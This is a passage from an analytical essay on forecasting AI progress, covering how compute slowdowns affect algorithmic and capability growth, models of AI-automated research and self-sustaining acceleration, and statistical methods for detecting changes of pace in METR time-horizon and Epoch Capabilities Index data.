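Better training data is a rival explanation. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to attribute to network design, because the two models have fairly similar designs. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text, material from paid experts and text generated by other models. Learning from a larger model can save much of the compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original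 BERT model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute (not counting the compute used to train BERT). Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by savings that depend on scale.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classes both the Transformer and mixture-of-experts designs as dependent on compute, and attributes a large part of the gains in language models to innovations that are not, such as FlashAttention. Gundlach and colleagues instead treat the mixture-of-experts saving as the same at every scale. The disagreement is partly about what to count. FlashAttention makes training faster on the same chips without reducing the number of operations, so Gundlach's measure does not include it. Gundlach has also pointed out in reply to comments that the paper covers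 innovations only up to 2023, which leaves out reinforcement learning and several newer designs and optimizers.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives some idea of how much researchers can improve algorithms without larger training runs. Participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on the same eight chips. METR reports that they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold gain. Much of the gain came from applying known methods, since techniques taken directly from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7 and ideas invented for the contest only 1.6. Over the longer period since GPT-2 in 2019, two analyses that METR cites found that the operations needed at this scale fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Algorithms therefore improve at a fixed training scale, though more slowly than most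 estimates for the frontier.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the standard model, with a single multiplier for all scales, is wrong. But they suggest that laboratories may have developed algorithms suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stayed scarce for a long time, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that improve small training runs. This is the Lucas critique applied to algorithms, since m would change with the path of compute. If Cunningham and colleagues are right, a slowdown would hurt progress less than the figure of 0.35 implies, at least once researchers had time to change direction.

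Scarce compute could also make the best innovations harder to find. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most compute to discover and validate. A laboratory short of chips might drop a method whose advantage appears only in large runs, because the method looks unremarkable in a small test.

### Two delays in one slowdown

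Compute therefore affects measured algorithmic progress in two ways. Savings that depend on scale respond as soon as training runs grow more slowly, while the supply of new ideas responds over the half-life in Jones's equation.

Suppose again that A triples every year while training and experimental compute both grow fourfold. With m at 0.35, scale contributes 0.48 to the growth rate of 1.10, and new ideas contribute the other 0.62. When compute growth falls to a doubling each year, the contribution from scale immediately halves to 0.24, and A grows 2.4-fold a year. New ideas then slow down too. If λ is 1, A's growth falls to 1.9-fold a year after one year and eventually approaches 1.7-fold. If λ is 0.3, it is 2.1-fold after one year. The sudden first drop comes from slower growth in scale, not from less productive research, and a forecast that extends the rate just after that drop would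 be too high, because growth continues to slow.

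## Models that turn a compute slowdown into a capability forecast

A model that forecasts the effect of a compute slowdown needs an equation for training, an equation for research on algorithms, and a guess about how much compute developers will have. Whitfill and colleagues published a simple model of this kind in November 2025. It predicts that halving compute growth would also halve growth in the time horizon. Other models assume that AI systems do part of the research, and in some of them progress can keep accelerating even if compute stops growing.

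### From compute growth to horizon growth

The first equation makes the time horizon a function of effective compute:

h = F(A · C)

Here h is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the multiplier for better algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

growth rate of h = γ · (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute.

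The second equation is Jones's model of research, with experimental compute E as the only input. In the long run, it makes A grow at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that laboratories divide their research and development compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, so C and E both grow at the same rate r as the total. Then

growth rate of h = γ · (1 + λ/β) · r

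Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth as long as γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. In this model, those growth rates require a constant γ, which makes F a power law.

Their numbers fit together well. They estimate γ at 0.454 and take a λ/β of about 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. Multiplying γ by 1 + λ/β gives about 0.89, so the horizon should grow slightly more slowly than compute. They reconstructed OpenAI's compute from tax filings and spending data and found that it had grown at nearly the same rate as the horizon since 2018.

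However, the match does not show that extra compute caused algorithms to improve. Sahal's result implies that steady growth would give a λ/β of 0.95 even if algorithms had improved for reasons unrelated to compute.

### A test on two families of models

To measure γ directly, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in algorithms. They used two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained using nearly the same recipe. If F is a power law, a plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should be a straight line for each family. The lines should have the same slope, because better algorithms raise a line without changing its slope.

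They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from scores on other benchmarks. This gave 30 data points. A single slope, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The points levelled off at the largest sizes, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text. If each model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla formula implies that going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowers loss as much as a 17-fold increase in compute split optimally between parameters and data, although it uses only about 9 times as many operations. Going from 70 to 405 billion lowers loss as much as about a 5-fold increase and uses nearly 6 times as many operations. Raw compute therefore understates the gain from the first step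 and overstates the gain from the second, which would make a straight-line relationship look curved. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's raw compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, the share of variation explained rose to 94.9%.

A curve that lets γ fall as compute grows did even better, at 97.2%. Whitfill and colleagues call their evidence broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two model families. Both date from 2024 and contain no reasoning models, so the elasticity of 0.454 may be wrong for compute that developers use for reinforcement learning.

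### Why compute might slow down

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the number of operations per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On that assumption, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The projections end in 2030, so they assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that.

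Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI had already given a reason to expect a slowdown. Larger investments in compute need more construction, which lengthens the time between planning a project and using the result:

| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
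| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho think investors are more likely to fund a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then decide about the next than to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Each step must then wait for the one before, and they estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would push that back to about 2035. Taking ten years instead of five would roughly halve the average growth rate of compute measured in dollars. Growth measured in operations would fall by less, because each dollar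 buys more operations as chips improve.

However, lead times can shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Edelman and Ho would have expected a project of that size to take about two years. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* is also more optimistic, concluding that investment, hardware and energy supply can all keep up with existing trends until 2030. Epoch AI has thus published arguments for both a compute slowdown and continued growth. A forecast of the time horizon can be wrong because it assumes the wrong compute path, even if the law it uses to convert compute into time horizon is right.

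### The forecasts

With OpenAI's projected compute, the model predicts that AI will reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, while extrapolating the old time trend gives 2029. The delay relative to the trend is seven years for an 80% success rate on one-month tasks, but only two years for a 50% success rate on one-week tasks.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose horizon growth falls to a fraction q of its old rate. A milestone that the trend would have reached D years after the slowdown then takes D/q years, so the delay is

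D · (1/q − 1)

If growth halves, the delay equals D, the time left until the milestone on the old trend, so one that was five years away comes five years late. On that trend, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by 1.2 to 1.5 years, so a slowdown delays it more.

If γ falls as compute grows, the delay for one-week tasks increases from two years to seven. Whitfill and colleagues therefore regard their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute diminish. But a falling γ is hard to reconcile with past trends. It should have made the horizon grow more and more slowly while compute grew steadily, yet that growth did not slow, so some other source of progress would have had to compensate.

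### How much of the slowdown the evidence supports

The test on Llama and Qwen supports the first equation, which links training compute to the horizon. It says nothing about the second, which links experimental compute to algorithms, and nearly half of the predicted slowdown comes from there. The table shows how much horizon growth would fall in the long run if growth in total compute dropped from fourfold to twofold a year, under different assumptions about research:

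| What drives better algorithms | Fall in horizon growth |
|---|---|
| The passage of time | 26% |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 2.5-fold a year | 38% |
| Compute and staff, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year | 43% |
| Compute alone | 50% |

All four rows fit the steady growth up to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that data from that period can't guarantee what happens afterwards.

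The third row uses the version of their model that includes human researchers. It gives people a weight of 0.67 and assumes that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI. They estimate that horizon growth falls by about 45%, close to the 43% in the table. This version could still understate the role of people, because Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, as in the second row. But if hiring slows along with compute, the fall is again 50%.

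The assumption of a fixed split between training and experiments is another weak point. Edelman and Ho note that their argument applies to a laboratory's total stock of compute. Laboratories might keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two more years, they add, by giving training a larger share. Suppose training uses 10% of the total and keeps growing fourfold a year while the total only doubles. With Whitfill's numbers, horizon growth would at first fall by 27% instead of 50%. This could not last long, because after three years training would use 80% of all compute and leave little for experiments.

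Horizon growth could also be proportional to compute growth for a reason unrelated to the research equation. To show how much past progress may have depended on scale, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case:

capability = min(A, C) · C

Better algorithms help here only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. Once A has overtaken C, capability equals C², so it grows at twice the rate of compute. Halving compute growth then halves capability growth, however fast research continues. If compute stopped growing, so would capability. The real effect is probably less extreme, but savings that grow with scale still move the answer towards the bottom of the table.

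### A model in which AI systems do the research

Whitfill and colleagues leave out AI labour. They assume that chips, rather than workers, limit research, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more compute. They say the model applies only until such a process begins.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) accounts for a slowdown in compute growth. The project's forecasters start with METR's trend in time horizons by release date and convert each date into effective compute. They then extend the curve to the time horizon they think an AI would need to replace a company's whole coding staff. Slower growth in chips or staff delays the date when AI is forecast to reach that horizon, and AI systems that help with research bring it forward.

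Up to that point, the delay formula above applies, with effective compute in place of the horizon. If growth in effective compute halves, the remaining time doubles. The delay then depends mainly on how much effective compute is still needed. The forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to need less effective compute than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has in effect an infinite horizon. This expectation moves the forecast date for full automation of coding closer, which shortens the delay from a slowdown. With one forecaster's settings, using a plain exponential curve instead puts full automation of coding five years later.

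After coding is automated, progress depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. According to a summary by METR's Thomas Kwa, taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, and research output is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. Putting this into Jones's equation, the growth rate g of algorithmic efficiency itself grows at the rate

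m · r + x − (β − m) · g

where r is the growth rate of training compute and x is the growth rate of experiments.

If m is smaller than β, ideas get harder to find faster than taste improves. Growth then settles at

g* = (m · r + x) / (β − m)

Once coding is automated, the supply of chips limits the number of experiments, so x rises and falls with r. Halving compute growth therefore halves g*, as in Whitfill's model. If m is larger than β, g keeps rising even when r and x are zero, so a compute slowdown only postpones the acceleration. This condition holds in 38% of the forecasters' simulations. In their median case, each doubling of research speed that comes from taste alone takes 20% longer than the one before.

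A forum version of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), includes an informal test of how the full model responds to slower inputs. A reader noticed that a small change to one time-horizon setting lengthened the gap between automated coding and superintelligence from 2.7 years to over 4. One of the developers suspected that the change had merely delayed automated coding until about 2040, when the model assumes slower growth in compute and staff. Delaying automated coding in other ways also gave gaps of about four years. The developer later noted that the change also affects how fast coding becomes automated, so slower inputs may not explain the whole difference.

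Another reader objected to using effective compute at all. This reader argued that, until AI greatly speeds up research or people stop investing, a straight line over time will predict better than a model that adjusts for investment. The reader cited a chart of semiconductor progress up to 2010, in which progress tracked the date slightly better than it tracked cumulative investment. Perhaps some progress takes a certain amount of time whatever the budget, and the forces that speed up and slow down the trend roughly cancel.

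Someone replied in the same discussion that if a huge cut in investment would break the trend, a moderate cut should slow it. Semiconductor investment also grew fairly steadily for decades, so by Sahal's result the two fits should be close whichever explanation is right. The reader conceded that cumulative investment would probably predict better after 2010, but thought this was only because investors had responded to the end of Moore's law.

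### Eight parameters instead of 33

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa complained that changing just one of them could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents Kwa's alternative, which has eight and does not use the time horizon. Its main equation is

dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

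Here L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when f reaches 0.99, each of those tasks gets a hundred times as much human labour. The exponent α determines how much this extra labour raises research output. When α is 0.21, near the middle of Kwa's range, output rises only 2.6-fold.

The fraction f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve:

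f = σ(v · ln(A · C / H))

where H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks and v sets how quickly automation spreads. At a middling v of 0.35, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 17 times as much effective compute.

Kwa assumed that compute would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly, and the model's median date for 99% automation was late 2032. Kwa did not report a run with halved compute growth, but the model's equations can be solved for that case. With every parameter at the middle of its range, they give 99% automation about 7 years after January 2026. If compute grows at half the assumed rate throughout, they give about 14 years.

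AI labour can't make up for the missing chips because α is too small. Close to full automation, a one percent rise in effective compute raises research output by α · v percent, while a one percent rise in A makes further progress harder by β percent. Progress could therefore sustain itself without more chips or staff only if α · v exceeded β. It never does in Kwa's ranges, where α · v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. Kwa deliberately chose conservative assumptions, including that AI never automates all research tasks.

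The parameters β and v have the most influence on the date. The relative importance of labour and compute has little effect, which Kwa attributes to both growing fast in the simulations. That explanation would fail if compute slowed while automation continued. A sensitivity analysis based on fast growth in both inputs can therefore make a parameter seem unimportant when it would matter a great deal in a slowdown.

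Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible. AI did very little research before 2025, so data from those years show almost none of the effect that distinguishes this model from a simpler one.

### When progress could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up while outside inputs, such as staff and compute, stay fixed. It occurs when the feedback from better AI to better research is strong enough. In the notation used so far, the strength of that feedback is

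φ = (λ/β) · k · q

Here k is the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit increase in the logarithm of effective compute, and q is the proportional rise in research effort for each additional point. If φ is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one.

Cunningham and colleagues set λ/β at 1 and k at 6.5, so q has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. For example, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. They estimate q from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so q is about 9% per point and φ is 0.56. The engineers probably overestimated the gain, and if AI only doubled their productivity, φ would be 0.28.

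Below the threshold, feedback does not protect progress from a compute slowdown. If staff and experimental compute together raise research effort at a rate x, the long-run growth rate of effective compute in this model is

(r + x) / (1 − φ)

At φ = 0.56, feedback makes effective compute grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI labour. If r and x both halve, this growth rate also halves, and the absolute loss is 2.3 times as large as it would be without feedback. Above the threshold of φ = 1, the formula no longer applies and growth keeps speeding up even with a fixed supply of chips. A forecaster can therefore use a rule like Whitfill's if they are confident that φ is well below 1, but not if they think it may soon reach 1.

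The forecast therefore depends most on q, which is also the least certain parameter. Cunningham and colleagues think q has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

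A visible speed-up would not show that the threshold had been crossed either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and notes that progress can be fast without crossing it, for instance because research has become more productive for other reasons. A system can also cross the threshold before progress visibly accelerates.

Compute shortages could weaken the feedback, depending on how well AI researchers can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this substitution with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive, and note that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as training runs do. If they have to, a fixed supply of chips would allow fewer and fewer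 useful experiments, however many AI researchers designed them.

AI systems may also run out of easy improvements. METR had AI agents try to speed up the NanoGPT training run and compared them with human contributors, whose labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This is evidence about spending more on the same agents. Better agents might get further before they stall.

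Even a real acceleration could be brief if AI speeds up only some parts of the work. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that step's compute use to almost nothing would about double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Progress could speed up during the spurt despite a shortage of chips, and a forecaster might conclude that compute no longer mattered. Once the spurt ended, further progress would again depend on growth in compute and staff.

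## Finding a change of pace in AI capability data

When a new model scores far above the trend, growth may have sped up for years or only for a few months, or the model may be an outlier. A forecaster has to establish from scores and dates alone that the pace has changed before arguing about causes. The evidence of a change in AI is good. Since 2024, several measures of capability have grown roughly two to three times as fast as before. It is harder to tell exactly when the change began and whether AI has improved as fast at ordinary work.

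### Lines, kinks and curves

Let y be the logarithm of the time horizon, or an ECI score, which already behaves like a logarithm. If growth never changes, y follows a straight line in the date T. If it changes once, the line has a kink:

y = a + g · T + d · max(0, T − B)

Here B is the date of the break. The last term is zero until then, so the growth rate is g before the break and g + d after it.

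A new kind of model might instead raise scores once without changing the growth rate. Suppose an index rises 14 points a year and also jumps once by 7 points. A forecaster who measures from just before the jump to a year later will find growth of 21 points, and a forecast at that rate will overshoot by another 7 points every year.

Growth could also accelerate smoothly. The most extreme common choice is a hyperbola:

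y = a + b/(t₀ − t)

In this hyperbola, y goes to infinity as the time t approaches t₀, so growth accelerates without limit toward a fixed date. Over a short period, the curve can be hard to distinguish from a line with a kink. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth in the time horizon fitted the data much better than a hyperbola.

### Why a free break date flatters the fit

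A kinked line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting d to zero gives the straight line back. Random scatter makes it fit better even when the underlying trend hasn't changed. The points usually happen to rise a little faster or slower after some date, and a computer that tries every date will find it.

If a forecaster picks one date in advance and compares average growth before and after it, the difference will exceed 1.96 standard errors about 5% of the time even when there is no real break. Ten independent tests would produce at least one such false alarm about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The rate is lower for a search over ten neighbouring dates, because the tests share most of their data, but it is still well above 5%.

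To account for this, the forecaster can compare the best break in the data with the best breaks that arise by chance. The forecaster fits a single straight line to the data and uses it to simulate thousands of histories with the same scatter but no break. Searching each one for its best break date shows how large a difference the search finds by chance. The break in the real data passes the test only if its difference is larger than 95% of the simulated ones. In a standard case, with a long series of independent yearly changes and no search in the first or last 15% of dates, the threshold rises from about two standard errors to about three.

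A quicker method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a curve for each constant it uses:

BIC = n · ln(S/n) + k · ln n

where n is the number of data points, S is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of fitted constants. The lowest BIC wins. With 15 models, a kink adds two constants, d and B, at a cost of 5.4, so it has to cut the squared errors by 30%. This can still be too lenient, because searching over dates gives a curve more freedom than an ordinary constant does.

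Cross-validation scores each curve by how well it forecasts later data, as in the hindcasts of industrial costs, so there is no need to count constants. A kink that fits only noise will tend to make those forecasts worse. But the method needs results from after the break, so it can't confirm a change until some time after it happens.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI used cross-validation in its April 2026 study of whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each:

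| Curve | Formula | Growth it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + b·t | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new slope, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined at a date chosen by BIC | At most one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Depends on p |
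| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | Acceleration in proportion to growth |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted every curve to a small set of early models and measured the errors on later models. It then added one observation and repeated the process. Before seeing the results, it chose errors over the next six months as the main score. It prepared the data in four ways, partly so that a busier release schedule would not look like faster progress. To test how stable the rankings were, it removed single data points or blocks of days and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

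Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models did best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the study could not determine the new growth rate.

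On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, too little to detect a break reliably.

Epoch AI separated reasoning models from the others knowing that reasoning had turned out to matter, which a forecaster at the time would not have known. The earliest training window for the ECI ended in June 2024, before developers had released any reasoning models, so nobody could have made this split from those data. The result is good evidence that the pace changed, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast the change.

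The split also doesn't prove that reasoning caused the acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that Epoch AI believes a faster ECI trend began in early 2024, months before the first reasoning models. Because the estimated break date differs by half a year between analyses, it can't be used to determine which innovation was responsible.

### The time horizon outran its 2025 trend

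Even when they first estimated a seven-month doubling time, Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have speeded up since 2024. The larger task set that METR adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, made the change more distinct:

| Period of model releases | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
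| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the newer tasks, METR (2026) gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which excludes the long-run estimate of 196 days. The interval for the original tasks, 129 to 211 days, includes that estimate. METR did not retest the oldest models, so the top row combines old and new estimates.

The old trend's forecasts soon proved wrong. The next table starts from the one-hour horizon that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR published the trend in March 2025, had on the newer tasks, and doubles it every seven months.

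| Model | Release | Seven-month trend | METR's estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 12 hours | 5 to 66 |

From GPT-5 onwards, the trend falls below the whole interval. The gap would be smaller if METR had underestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes. In January 2026, however, METR put growth since its paper nine months earlier at about sixfold. Doubling every seven months would have given 2.4-fold growth.

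After Opus 4.6, models began to exceed the range the scale could measure. Todd suggested watching whether Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that April, reached 6 hours at an 80% success rate. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, it reached about 4 hours, compared with about 1 hour for Opus 4.6. That is a large gain in two months, though a single model has little effect on a fitted trend.

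In METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. It puts the doubling time on the earlier chart at four months. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

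### The ECI is also above its trend

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the time horizon is doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure.

The newest models are ahead of even this faster trend. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A line starting at GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 and rising 14 points a year would have reached about 167 or 168 by then. If GPT-5 was on the trend, Fable 5.2 reached its score five or six months early. OpenAI's internal version of the index has also risen somewhat faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

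The estimated change in growth rate depends on which models are included. With unreleased Anthropic models included, METR estimated that the company's internal index, the AECI, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the growth rate afterwards.

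Two indices can also look like independent evidence when they are not. Todd compared an estimate that put Mythos on Epoch AI's trend with Anthropic's own index, which showed six months of progress in two months. A commenter pointed out that both used Anthropic's scores, the first after conversion to Epoch AI's scale.

### Errors that look like acceleration

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate, but an error that grows from older models to newer ones looks just like a change of pace.

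When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. Measured growth between the two models therefore rose from 34-fold to 89-fold, though neither model had changed. METR considers the new task set better, but thinks it probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend.

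The newest models are also the most sensitive to how METR analyses the results, because few tasks are hard enough to show where they fail. In March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry tried reasonable alternatives on Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on its 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls to 9 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR keeps private | Falls to 7.2 hours |
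| Cap human task times at 8 hours | Falls by 10 to 15% |
| Correct for errors in human task times | Falls by roughly 25 to 40% |

Oddly, changing a model's occasional failures on easy tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon. Those failures make METR's curve slope more gently, which pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. Changing them to successes also almost doubles the 80% horizon.

The correction for human task times matters most for the acceleration, because it made little difference to 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. It would therefore flatten the end of the trend, but not enough to restore the earlier, slower trend. Even if Opus 4.6's horizon were 7.2 hours and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at one hour, horizons would have doubled about every four months between the two models.

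*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found a similar growth rate after allowing for uncertainty in human completion times and for people's failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If so, their times would make those tasks look too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

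Equal multiples of human time may not mean equal progress, either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while difficulty rises steadily elsewhere. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so time horizons probably exaggerate their progress in 2024. This effect can't explain the growth from 1 hour to 5.3 hours between February and November 2025, which was all above that range.

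Some of the most quoted results also rested on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of between one and four hours in the original set, the range that leading models occupied in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a laboratory could have trained for them, perhaps without meaning to. Time Horizon 1.1 has more long tasks, with 31 of at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

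### Gains on tests and gains at work

All these corrections concern tasks with automatic scoring. Ordinary work is less tidy, and AI could be improving at a different pace there. METR's *Notes* describe a study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks scored by automated tests. The study found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests.

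OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rare record of how the company's coding agents performed on real tasks over time. Between March and October 2026, their completion rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that runs models for users.

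From such data, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

The growth rate depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR's S-shaped curve can be fitted to OpenAI's four percentages, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks:

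| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6x |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on the benchmarks. The 80% horizon hardly changed, which supports Naam's point about reliability. Gains were proportionally larger on longer tasks, so the October curve slopes more gently and the gap between the two horizons widens. Both figures are rough, especially the 80% horizon, which is extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the data.

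OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If the tasks got harder, the success rates would understate progress. METR never claimed that its horizons applied to all work. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee, not by someone who knows the project. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were much longer in some fields than in others. METR's caveats reasonably explain the size of the gap, but they don't explain why the 80% horizon grew so slowly at OpenAI.

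### Refitting after a break

Once growth has changed, a forecaster who uses only dates can refit the line and follow the new pace, with a delay. Suppose the forecaster always fits a straight line to the last two years of evenly spaced releases. If the break happened a fraction p of the way back through that window, the new slope reflects a share

p² · (3 − 2p)

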